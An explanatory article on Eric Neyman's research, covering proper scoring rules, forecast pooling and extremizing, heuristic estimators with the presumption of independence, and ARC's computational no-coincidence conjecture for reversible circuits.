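# Eric Neyman on heuristic arguments and the computational no-coincidence principle

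## Neyman's background and his research on combining forecasts

Eric Neyman is a theoretical computer scientist at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do. He did his doctorate at Columbia University under Tim Roughgarden and completed his thesis in 2024. He interned at ARC for part of 2022 and later returned as a researcher. On his website, Neyman says he is working toward an algorithm that learns explanations of surprising behaviours in neural networks. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, places ARC within mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by how its internal parts work, and describes ARC's approach as systematic and theoretically grounded.

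His doctoral research was mostly about how to pay for forecasts and what to do when several of them disagree. His thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), gives the subject its name. Bayesian epistemology studies how a person who holds probabilities should revise them as evidence arrives. If 0.1% of people have a disease, and a test comes up positive ten times as often in the sick as in the healthy, a positive result should raise a patient's probability of having the disease to about 1%. With five tests the calculation is harder, because two tests may tend to go wrong together, and a patient who treats them as independent will revise the probability too far. Often nobody knows how the tests are related. "Algorithmic" refers to the practice in theoretical computer science of looking for the best answer attainable when information is missing, computing power or communication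 is limited, or informants have interests of their own. Six of the thesis's seven technical chapters concern forecasters and their beliefs. The seventh, on heuristic estimation, came out of his work with ARC.

### Scoring rules and pooling methods

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for paying a forecaster under which she expects to earn the most by reporting the probabilities she believes. One simple formula that lacks this property pays a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 by saying so, but 0.70 by saying that sun is certain.

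There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, but most applications use one of two. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between her report and the perfect forecast, which puts 100% on what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The two rules differ sharply for probabilities near zero. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores worse than one who gave it 1% by only 0.036 points under the quadratic rule, but by 2.3 points under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

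*Pooling* means combining several forecasts into one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add to 100%. If two forecasts give the same event probabilities of 10% and 50%, the linear pool is 30% and the logarithmic pool is 25%. The logarithmic pool is easiest to calculate using odds. The two forecasts correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, the geometric mean of 1/9 and 1 is 1/3, and odds of 1 to 3 correspond to 25%.

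The logarithmic pool gives more weight to a confident "no" than the linear pool does. Neyman illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and found nothing, so she gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert has done the same with the second bed. Anyone who trusts both should bet heavily on the third bed. The linear pool gives it 49.98%, the same as each expert did alone, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%.

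In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show that each scoring rule has a corresponding pooling method, defined using a quantity they call exposure. For a yes-or-no event, exposure amounts to the difference between what a forecaster will receive if the event happens and what she will receive if it does not. This difference is zero for someone who reports 50% and large for someone who reports 90%. The pooled forecast is the one whose exposure equals the average of the experts' exposures, weighted by how much the aggregator trusts each expert.

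Under the quadratic rule, exposure rises linearly with the reported probability, so averaging exposures means averaging probabilities, which is linear pooling. Under the logarithmic rule, exposure is the logarithm of the odds, so averaging exposures means averaging log odds, which is logarithmic pooling. The two best-known scoring rules therefore yield the two best-known pooling methods, a match that Neyman and Roughgarden had not found in earlier work.

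A theorem about guaranteed profit shows that this is more than a coincidence. Suppose an agent must submit a forecast and will be paid under some scoring rule. She knows nothing about the subject, so she hires experts and pays each of them under the same rule, scaled by that expert's weight. Her profit is her own score minus the weighted average of theirs, which is also her expected gain over picking one expert at random and copying the forecast. According to the theorem, the pool that belongs to the rule is the only report that maximizes her smallest possible profit.

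With the two forecasts above, equal weights and the logarithmic rule, an agent who reports the logarithmic pool of 25% gains 0.11 over the experts' average score whether or not the event happens. If she reports 30% instead, she gains 0.29 if it happens but only 0.04 if it does not, so her worst case is lower. The pool's profit is always the same for every outcome, which is why no other report can match its worst case. A report that did would have to score at least as well as the pool whatever happened. Someone who believed the pooled probability could then report the other number and lose nothing, which a proper rule forbids.

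With more than two outcomes, some scoring rules have no forecast with the required exposure, though the quadratic and logarithmic rules always do. The result also means that experts can collude against whoever pays for their forecasts. If two experts believe 10% and 50% and are each paid under the logarithmic rule, they can agree to both report 25%. Together they then earn about 0.22 more than if they had reported honestly, whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter pointed out this kind of collusion in 2011 and asked whether a payment scheme could prevent it. Another chapter of Neyman's thesis gives a scheme that prevents collusion as they defined it, but leaves open whether broader kinds can be prevented.

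### Learning which forecasters to trust

So far the weights have been taken as given, but an aggregator would naturally learn them from the experts' track records, raising the weight of those who have done well. The usual measure of success for such a procedure is *regret*, the aggregator's total loss over many rounds minus the total loss under the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. A procedure learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

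Neyman and Roughgarden's first paper already solves the problem for bounded scoring rules. The pooled forecast's score is a concave function of the weights, so a standard method that adjusts the weights in small steps toward higher scores keeps regret to the order of √T. This guarantee fails for logarithmic scores, which are unbounded, as a short example in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows. There are two experts, and the aggregator starts by giving the first at least half the weight. An adversary, who picks the worst case for the aggregator, has this expert assign an outcome the probability e^(−T), has the other expert say 50%, and then makes the outcome happen. Logarithmic pooling gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence, so the pool also gives the outcome a tiny probability, and the aggregator loses at least about T/2 in a single round. The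 second expert is perfect from then on, so the aggregator can never make up the deficit.

In this example the first expert is absurdly wrong, and the adversary is free to arrange that. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every expert is *calibrated*, meaning that when an expert says 10%, the outcome has a 10% chance given that report. A calibrated expert may know very little, but she almost never makes an error this large. An outcome to which she gives probability e^(−T) occurs with probability e^(−T), so even a loss of size T adds almost nothing to the expected total. The adversary still has considerable power, because the assumption doesn't specify how the experts' forecasts are correlated.

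Under this assumption their algorithm has expected regret of order √T log T. It must fix its weights before it sees the round's forecasts, because otherwise it could choose weights that produce nearly any number and would no longer be learning which experts to trust. The proof needs an extra argument for experts whose weights have fallen very low, because the adversary can make exactly those experts the best informed. But doing so raises their weights again, which limits the further damage the adversary can do. The bound is close to the best possible for this family of algorithms, since none of them can achieve regret below order √T with a constant step size.

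The result's practical value depends on the calibration assumption. Neyman and Roughgarden defend it on two grounds: a forecaster who reasons correctly from evidence is calibrated however little evidence she has, and several studies have found that modern neural networks are calibrated when trained with a loss such as the logarithmic loss. Neyman and Roughgarden also get the same bound from the weaker assumption that no expert understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. This still excludes an expert who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, which people do quite often.

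### Overlapping evidence and extremizing

Neither pool described so far accounts for how the experts formed their opinions. For example, two experts might be forecasting the next flip of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each sees one earlier flip come up heads and raises their forecast of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because two heads have then come up. Both pools give 2/3 in either case, and an aggregator who sees only the two forecasts cannot tell which case she is in.

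Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask how well an aggregator can do when she does not know how the experts' information fits together. The setting differs a little from that of the earlier papers in that the experts estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth, and squared error measures the quality of an estimate. The paper compares the aggregator with an ideal observer who knows everything the experts know and how it fits together. That observer improves on the *prior*, the best estimate before any expert speaks, and an aggregation method's ratio is the fraction of that improvement it achieves.

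Without some restriction on the experts' information, nothing can be guaranteed. Suppose two experts each receive a random bit, and the quantity they are forecasting is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine the answer, but neither bit alone gives any information about it, so each expert reports 1/2 and the aggregator must do the same. Pieces of information like these, which are useful only in combination, are called complements. The paper therefore requires the experts' information to be *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each further piece of information is worth less the more one already has.

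The simplest version of this condition, which Neyman and Roughgarden call weak substitutes, is too weak to guarantee a ratio better than 1/k. Copying a random one of the k experts achieves that ratio whenever the condition holds, but they construct a case that meets the condition and in which no method does better. In this case, a number r between 1 and k is chosen at random, and any r experts together know the answer while any fewer know nothing. Averaged over r, each extra expert adds the same amount, so the condition holds. But unless r is 1, every expert reports the prior and the aggregator learns nothing.

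Their stronger condition, *projective substitutes*, concerns how well one group of experts can predict another group's estimate. It requires that announcing any one expert's information to both groups never makes this prediction worse. This rules out the case just described, and under this condition the plain average of k forecasts achieves a ratio of at least about 1.866/k. The proof uses the fact that the squared error of an average equals the experts' average squared error minus a term that measures how much they disagree. Averaging therefore gains a lot when the experts disagree widely, and when they don't, projective substitutes implies that they are already fairly accurate. Without knowledge of the prior, no method can guarantee more than 2/k − 1/k², so averaging is close to the best available.

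An aggregator who does know the prior can do better by *extremizing*, which means moving the average further from the prior:

estimate = prior + d × (average − prior), with d greater than 1.

The reason is that, as in the coin example, each expert has moved away from the prior based on only part of the evidence. If most of them moved in the same direction, someone who saw all the evidence would probably have moved further than the average expert. With the right factor d, the guarantee rises to about 2.598/k, which is higher than any method that ignores the prior can achieve.

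| Number of experts | Average, then extremize | Ceiling without the prior | Average | Copy a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.336 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.143 |

The recommended factor is 1.292 for two experts and rises toward √3, about 1.732, as their number grows. Suppose economic growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.33%. The factor for three experts is about 1.42, which gives an extremized forecast of roughly 0.6%.

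The factor stays modest because it has to be a compromise between cases with different ideal factors. The ideal factor is k if the experts' evidence is independent and the quantity is the sum of that evidence, but 1 if they all saw the same evidence. An aggregator with reason to believe that either case holds should use a different factor. The guaranteed improvement also falls as experts are added, and with seven it is less than a third of the ideal improvement. These guarantees are for the worst case and give little indication of typical performance. Neyman reports that the state of the art for real forecasts includes logarithmic pooling followed by extremizing. This combination has good empirical support, but the theorem, which concerns plain averages and squared error, does not directly cover it.

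### Paying for effort

These results all take the experts' knowledge as given, but a forecaster can usually learn more if the reward justifies it. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models this with a coin of unknown bias. An expert must estimate the chance that the coin lands heads, and she may first make as many practice flips as she likes at a fixed cost each. Every proper scoring rule gives her an incentive to report her estimate honestly, but the rules differ in how long she keeps flipping, even after they are rescaled so that a perfectly informed expert would expect the same pay under each and an uninformed one would expect nothing. The difference comes from how sharply her expected score curves upward as her belief changes, because that curvature determines the value of one more flip. The paper derives a single index that predicts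 her average error when flips are cheap, and finds the rule that minimises it. Better incentives still bring diminishing returns, because the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the cost per flip, so flips must become sixteen times cheaper to halve it.

The familiar rules do rather well in this analysis. For average error, a known but less common rule is very close to optimal. As the measure penalizes large misses more heavily, first the logarithmic rule and then the quadratic rule comes close. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), however, finds that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from optimal. The two findings do not contradict each other, because that paper's model allows more complicated things to forecast but only two levels of effort. Together they suggest that the ranking of rules depends heavily on what the forecaster can do to improve.

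### The pseudorandomness contest

In December 2020 Neyman ran a contest for readers of his blog that tested scoring and pooling in practice. *Pseudorandomness Contest* (Neyman, 2021) describes the design. In the first round, entrants had ten minutes to write down a random-looking string of 150 zeros and ones, using only their minds. Neyman mixed the 62 strings he received with 62 computer-generated ones, and in the second round he asked participants for the probability that each of the 124 was really random. This round drew 27 entries, including one from a team of two.

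He scored them with the quadratic rule, scaled so that an answer of 50% earned nothing, a correct certainty earned one point and a wrong certainty lost three. The results appear in *Pseudorandomness Contest: Prizes, Results, and Analysis*. With each guesser's answers weighted by their score, the group judged most of the human strings more likely fake than real, but only 5 of the 62 computer strings. The most common giveaway was a shortage of long runs. A random string of this length has about a 0.5% chance of containing no run of five equal digits, but 10 of the 62 human strings had none.

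Individual entrants did badly, with a median score of −1.4 and a mean of −5.5, and 14 of the 27 would have done better by answering 50% every time. Every entry was overconfident, although Neyman counts three as close to calibrated and notes that two of the computer's strings looked unusually fake. On average, entrants would have gained most by moving their answers about halfway back toward 50%. Someone who sorted 70% of the strings correctly, which almost nobody managed, would still score zero if they claimed 90% confidence every time. Some of the overconfidence may have been deliberate. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in people who want a high expected score, and a few entrants said afterwards that they had given extreme answers to improve their chance of a prize.

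One reader calculated that a plain average of everyone's guesses, excluding entrants' guesses about their own strings, would have scored 19.5 and tied for fourth place, while the winning team scored 28.5. The average would have beaten a randomly chosen entrant's expected score by about 25 points, under the scoring rule that corresponds to linear pooling. Even an average of only the guesses from entrants who scored below 10 would have scored 14.5.

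The contest also fits poorly with some of the theory's assumptions. Logarithmic pooling would have done badly without some adjustment, because a single answer of 0% forces the whole pool to 0%, and the winning team gave that answer for three strings that were real. The reader found that moving the average toward the prior of 50% would have raised its score slightly, to 19.8, so extremizing, which moves it away from the prior, would have lost points. The case for extremizing assumes that each forecaster has drawn the right conclusion from partial evidence, but these forecasters' answers were already too extreme.

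## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

The forecasters in Neyman's doctoral research are uncertain about events, but a mathematician can be just as uncertain about a fixed number that is infeasible to compute, such as how many twin primes lie below 2^256. Mathematicians often still reason their way to an estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether this kind of reasoning can have formal rules, as proof does.

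Their first example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the number two above it has about the same chance. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard, so the argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1/ln² N. The first N numbers should therefore contain about N/ln² N twin prime pairs. For example, there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

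The *presumption of independence* makes this possible. Someone who can estimate two quantities, but knows nothing about how they relate, estimates their product by multiplying the two estimates. She revises the result if an argument later reveals a relationship.

Sometimes the revision is drastic. The same reasoning applied to x and x+1 also predicts about N/ln² N pairs of primes, and it gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for random variation in where the primes fall, but not for the possibility that the argument had missed a relationship between x and x+1.

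Evenness also changes the twin-prime estimate, though much less. If x is odd then so is x+2, so both numbers are odd half the time, whereas independence would give a quarter. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, because the chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, while independence gives 4/9. Corrections for all the larger primes bring the total factor to about 1.32.

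Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, a simple independence argument gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. The case n = 3 is subtler. The argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but it predicts only about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which had about a 5% chance under the argument. This is because an algebraic formula turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians found this formula centuries before anyone proved the full theorem. Christiano and colleagues expect most failures of heuristic estimates to have a discoverable reason of this kind, a view close to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence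 principle.

Terence Tao had already stated the presumption of independence in a 2012 blog post on another conjecture in number theory, where he called it the "basic heuristic". He added a second rule, which is to treat events with a known link as independent once one has allowed for that link. Christiano and colleagues propose no change to either rule, but they look for a procedure that doesn't rely on a mathematician to judge whether a link is obvious or suspected. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on these rules for more than 75% of the conjectures. They add that this figure deserves limited trust because, without a formal standard, they cannot rule out their own bias.

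### From proof verifiers to heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof, and checks whether the proof is valid. If it isn't, the statement could still be true or false. A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set Π of heuristic arguments in some formal language, and returns a best guess of Y's value, written G(Y | Π). It must return a number however few arguments it receives. It takes a set of arguments because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle the question. If one person has a reason to think Y is large and another has a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine the two reasons.

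Neither program searches for arguments. An estimator need not even estimate 2 × 2 as 4 until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Four of them have exact definitions:

- Constants: the estimate of a constant c is c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
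- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π that contains π.
- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments does not change the estimate.

The other two are informal, because nobody has defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related:

- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
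- Presumption of independence: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

Linearity rules out one plausible estimator, which accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimate of AB is 1/4, since A and B must both be 1 for the product to be 1. The midpoint estimator has only the bounds 0 and 1, so it returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for the sum. Its separate estimates add up to 2, whereas linearity requires them to add up to 1.

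In more careful candidates, the presumption of independence can still conflict with respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. An estimator that presumes it to be zero estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance is a good repair in this case. The same failure occurs with relationships among larger groups of variables, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient repair for those. For this reason, cumulant propagation, their own best candidate, satisfies every property except respect for proofs.

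Random sampling would estimate many of these quantities well, with much less trouble. To find out how often a boolean circuit (a fixed sequence of logical operations on bits) outputs 1, one can run it on random inputs and count. But sampling is impractical for very rare outputs. Distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) would take about 2^256 samples. Sampling also doesn't show why a circuit that outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs almost certainly does so on most others. ARC is ultimately interested in neural networks, where the rare output might be a catastrophic failure that never appears in testing.

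### Valid arguments that mislead

Christiano and colleagues do not expect every valid argument to bring even an ideal estimator's estimate closer to the truth, and the list of six properties does not require it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing more is known, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

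Someone who selects the arguments can deliberately make the estimate less accurate. If 50 terms of a sum are +1 and 50 are −1, the default estimate of 0 is correct, but proofs that the 50 positive terms are +1 raise it to 50. A proof verifier rejects false proofs, but rejecting false arguments would not prevent this error, because every argument here is sound.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite series with a finite sum. A third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks along the series. Two debaters take turns revealing terms, one arguing for a high total and the other for a low one. Each positive term outweighs the reply to it, so the estimate grows without limit. In another construction, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but a determined arguer can always push the estimate close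 to either end.

A reasoner who knew how someone had picked the arguments could correct for the selection, but an estimator has only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues think the problem arises only for badly behaved quantities such as these sums. They write that if a subtler version affected arbitrary quantities, no estimator could reliably settle on the answers that good heuristic arguments support, and the whole attempt at formalization would be in doubt.

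### Linearity and proofs in boolean circuits

Chapter 9 of Neyman's thesis shows that an efficient algorithm can satisfy two of the properties together, linearity and respect for proofs, when estimating how often a boolean circuit outputs 1. Linearity here means that if one fixes any input bit of a circuit to 0, and then to 1, the estimate for the original circuit must be the average of the estimates for the two resulting circuits. Respect for proofs applies to any proven linear inequality, for example that one circuit outputs 1 at most as often as another, but not to every provable fact. If a proof shows that the frequency is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, and the estimator has no way to tell which, an estimate of 1/2 could be reasonable.

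The algorithm first collects all the linear constraints that the supplied proofs establish. It adds those that follow from how versions of the same circuit, with different bits fixed, must relate to each other. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find frequencies that satisfy every constraint. Finally, it fits a simple additive model of the circuit's output on each input to those frequencies, and averages the model to get its estimate. Linearity holds automatically because the estimates for all versions of a circuit are averages of the same model.

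Neyman illustrates this with logical formulas made of k clauses, all of which must hold. A clause holds if at least one of three input bits has the value that the clause specifies for it. If the specified values are random, a clause holds with probability 7/8, so formulas with the same bits in each clause hold on (7/8)^k of inputs on average. For each bit, one can also prove the average over only the formulas that specify the same values for that bit as the given formula. Given these proofs, the algorithm starts with (7/8)^k and adds the difference between each bit's average and (7/8)^k.

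Even given a proof that a circuit never outputs a negative number, respect for proofs does not stop the algorithm from giving negative estimates for particular inputs. The algorithm needs a separate argument for each input to rule this out, and there are exponentially many inputs. According to the thesis, one cannot hope to strengthen respect for proofs so that a single general proof covers every input, while also keeping linearity.

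A more basic flaw in the algorithm is that uninformative arguments change its estimates, which the irrelevant-arguments property was meant to rule out. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They conclude that linearity and respect for proofs are not strict enough to single out a reasonable estimator, and they look for a further property that would. Neyman is the paper's corresponding author.

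### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

It starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A person who expects the next piece of evidence to raise her estimate should raise it now, so her current estimate should equal what she expects her later estimate to be.

The paper's running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so it estimates the sum as 90. An argument then proves that the digit for √101 is 5 by showing that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876². The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The other nineteen digits keep their default of 4.5 because the estimator does not treat one digit as a sample of the rest. Proving that the next digit is 4 brings the estimate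 back to 90, and proving all twenty brings it to the true value of 78. The first estimate was 12 too high, but nothing available at the start could have shown whether it was too high or too low.

The most direct way to formalize the principle is *iterated estimation*, which requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′.

The inner estimate uses the larger set of arguments, and the outer estimate is a prediction of the inner one based only on the smaller set. In the example, an estimator with no arguments should predict that its estimate after processing the √101 proof will be 90. That estimate will be 90.5, but the estimator has to process the proof to find this out.

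Christiano and colleagues see two problems with this. First, an estimator could satisfy the formula while being no better than before. It could check whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′) without any reasoning about Y. They leave open whether an estimator that does this could also respect proofs. Second, the formula constrains the estimator only on expressions that contain its own code, so it gives little help in working out what the estimator should return for simple inputs.

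They therefore try replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a chosen probability distribution of expressions. An estimator f is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero, which means that adding a multiple of X to the estimator cannot reduce its average squared error. When X is the constant 1, accuracy means only that f is right on average. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ would remove its error. Linear regression produces accurate estimators, which suggests merging arguments by running a regression with the estimate from each argument as a predictor.

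For products of normal variables, this merger is too hard to compute. The average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero is a sum over all the ways to pair them up, where each pairing contributes the product of its covariances. Four variables have three pairings, but twenty have more than 650 million. A heuristic argument can add up a structured subset of the pairings efficiently. Merging two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how strongly they correlate, which here means counting the pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues show that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof converts a logical formula into two sets of pairings that share exactly one pairing for each way of satisfying the formula.

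This result covers only linear combinations of the two partial sums. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no efficient method of any kind gives an accurate merger. Their sampling algorithm achieves approximate accuracy in many cases, but it can take exponentially long when the two sets overlap almost completely.

The permanent of a matrix raises a different problem. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. Treating the choices in different rows as independent gives an estimate based on the row sums. The column sums give a similar estimate, and the sum of the whole matrix gives a cruder one. This time, regression can merge the three estimates accurately over matrices with random normal entries. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the row and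 column estimates are 0, the whole-matrix estimate is slightly positive, and the regression subtracts a multiple of it. The merged estimate is therefore negative, even though a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

A more natural merger for such matrices multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. If a 2 × 2 matrix has ones in its first column and zeros in its second, the row estimate is 0.5, the column estimate is 0 and the whole-matrix estimate is 0.5, so the merger correctly gives 0. It is never negative on such matrices, but it fails the accuracy conditions. Christiano and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditions are wrong, since they exclude a merger with a good justification. They also object that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, even though the estimate is supposed to depend only on the arguments. They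 reject accuracy but have no replacement they find satisfactory.

They have no solution to cherry-picked arguments either. One proposal, which Jacob Hilton of ARC calls surprise accounting, would penalize an argument for each computation it contains. Someone could still fool the estimator, but a search for good arguments would favour short explanations over long lists of calculated terms.

Nobody has announced an estimator that meets all six properties. Christiano and colleagues knew of none in 2022, and the 2024 paper describes finding a reasonable estimator as an important and difficult open problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an ARC researcher, reports none. It presents the matching sampling principle as central to the group's current work. This principle developed from heuristic estimation and sets random sampling as the standard to match.

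## The computational no-coincidence conjecture and the effort to beat sampling

A heuristic estimator can correct a bad estimate only if the error has a reason that someone can identify. ARC's grounds for expecting such reasons go back to Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3s made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, a mathematician would expect an explanation, and there is no sign of one. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

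The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but in 2025 they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version for circuits in 2023, and Neyman presented it in February 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

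### The conjecture

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is a bijection, so that the input can always be recovered from the output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

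- If C has property P, then some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The case n = 20 shows how unlikely P is to hold by coincidence. The circuit acts on 60 bits, and 2^40 of its inputs end in 20 zeros. If it behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a 2^(−20) chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−1,048,576), or roughly 10^(−455,000).

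The number of circuits is tiny by comparison. Neyman builds a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, with random wiring, where each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. For n = 20 this gives fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so chance alone should not produce even one with property P.

Some circuits do have property P, however. A circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, so its structure explains why it has the property. ARC's idea is that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains it, and that a short advice string can identify that structure.

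ARC had previously tried ordinary boolean circuits with one output bit, taking "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. This failed because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property isn't surprising, and because a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Giving the circuit n output bits and requiring that they never all be zero solved only the second problem. An earlier attempt, according to Jacob Hilton of ARC, concerned graphs with unusually many triangles, where the principle was true for uninteresting reasons.

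### Why 99% is different from 100%

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a coNP problem, because a single input that breaks the property proves the "no". It is also as hard as any problem in coNP. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, its advice strings would be short proofs for all of coNP, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, think NP and coNP differ.

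The hardness proof converts an ordinary circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, into a reversible circuit whose 3n bits are split into three blocks, x, y and z. The reversible circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If some x makes D output 1, an input with that x and a z of all zeros comes out unchanged, which violates property P. The property therefore holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable (never outputs 1). A footnote in Neyman's post mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.

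Under the 99% requirement, V does not have to solve this problem. It can accept every circuit that visibly has this three-block layout, whether or not D is satisfiable, because random circuits almost never have it. Neyman gives a similar example, a circuit that ignores its first n bits and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible structure. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 1/e. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it can also accept those that don't.

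The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. Neyman suspects that "all but an exponentially small share" would also work, and says he chose 99% to keep the statement simple but still bold enough for many theoretical computer scientists to doubt it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, posted in March 2025, shows that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

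The conjecture appears to have no published proof or refutation as of December 2026. ARC expects that even if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still be able to find a specific verifier that very probably works.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They replace the random circuit with a wide network that has random weights, and property P with the condition that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. For this to be a coincidence, the network's outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent. They show that this requires the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, to have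 an average of zero over a standard normal input. The tanh function meets this requirement, but the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets it only if a constant is subtracted from its output. Without that subtraction, the outputs for different inputs become more alike at every layer.

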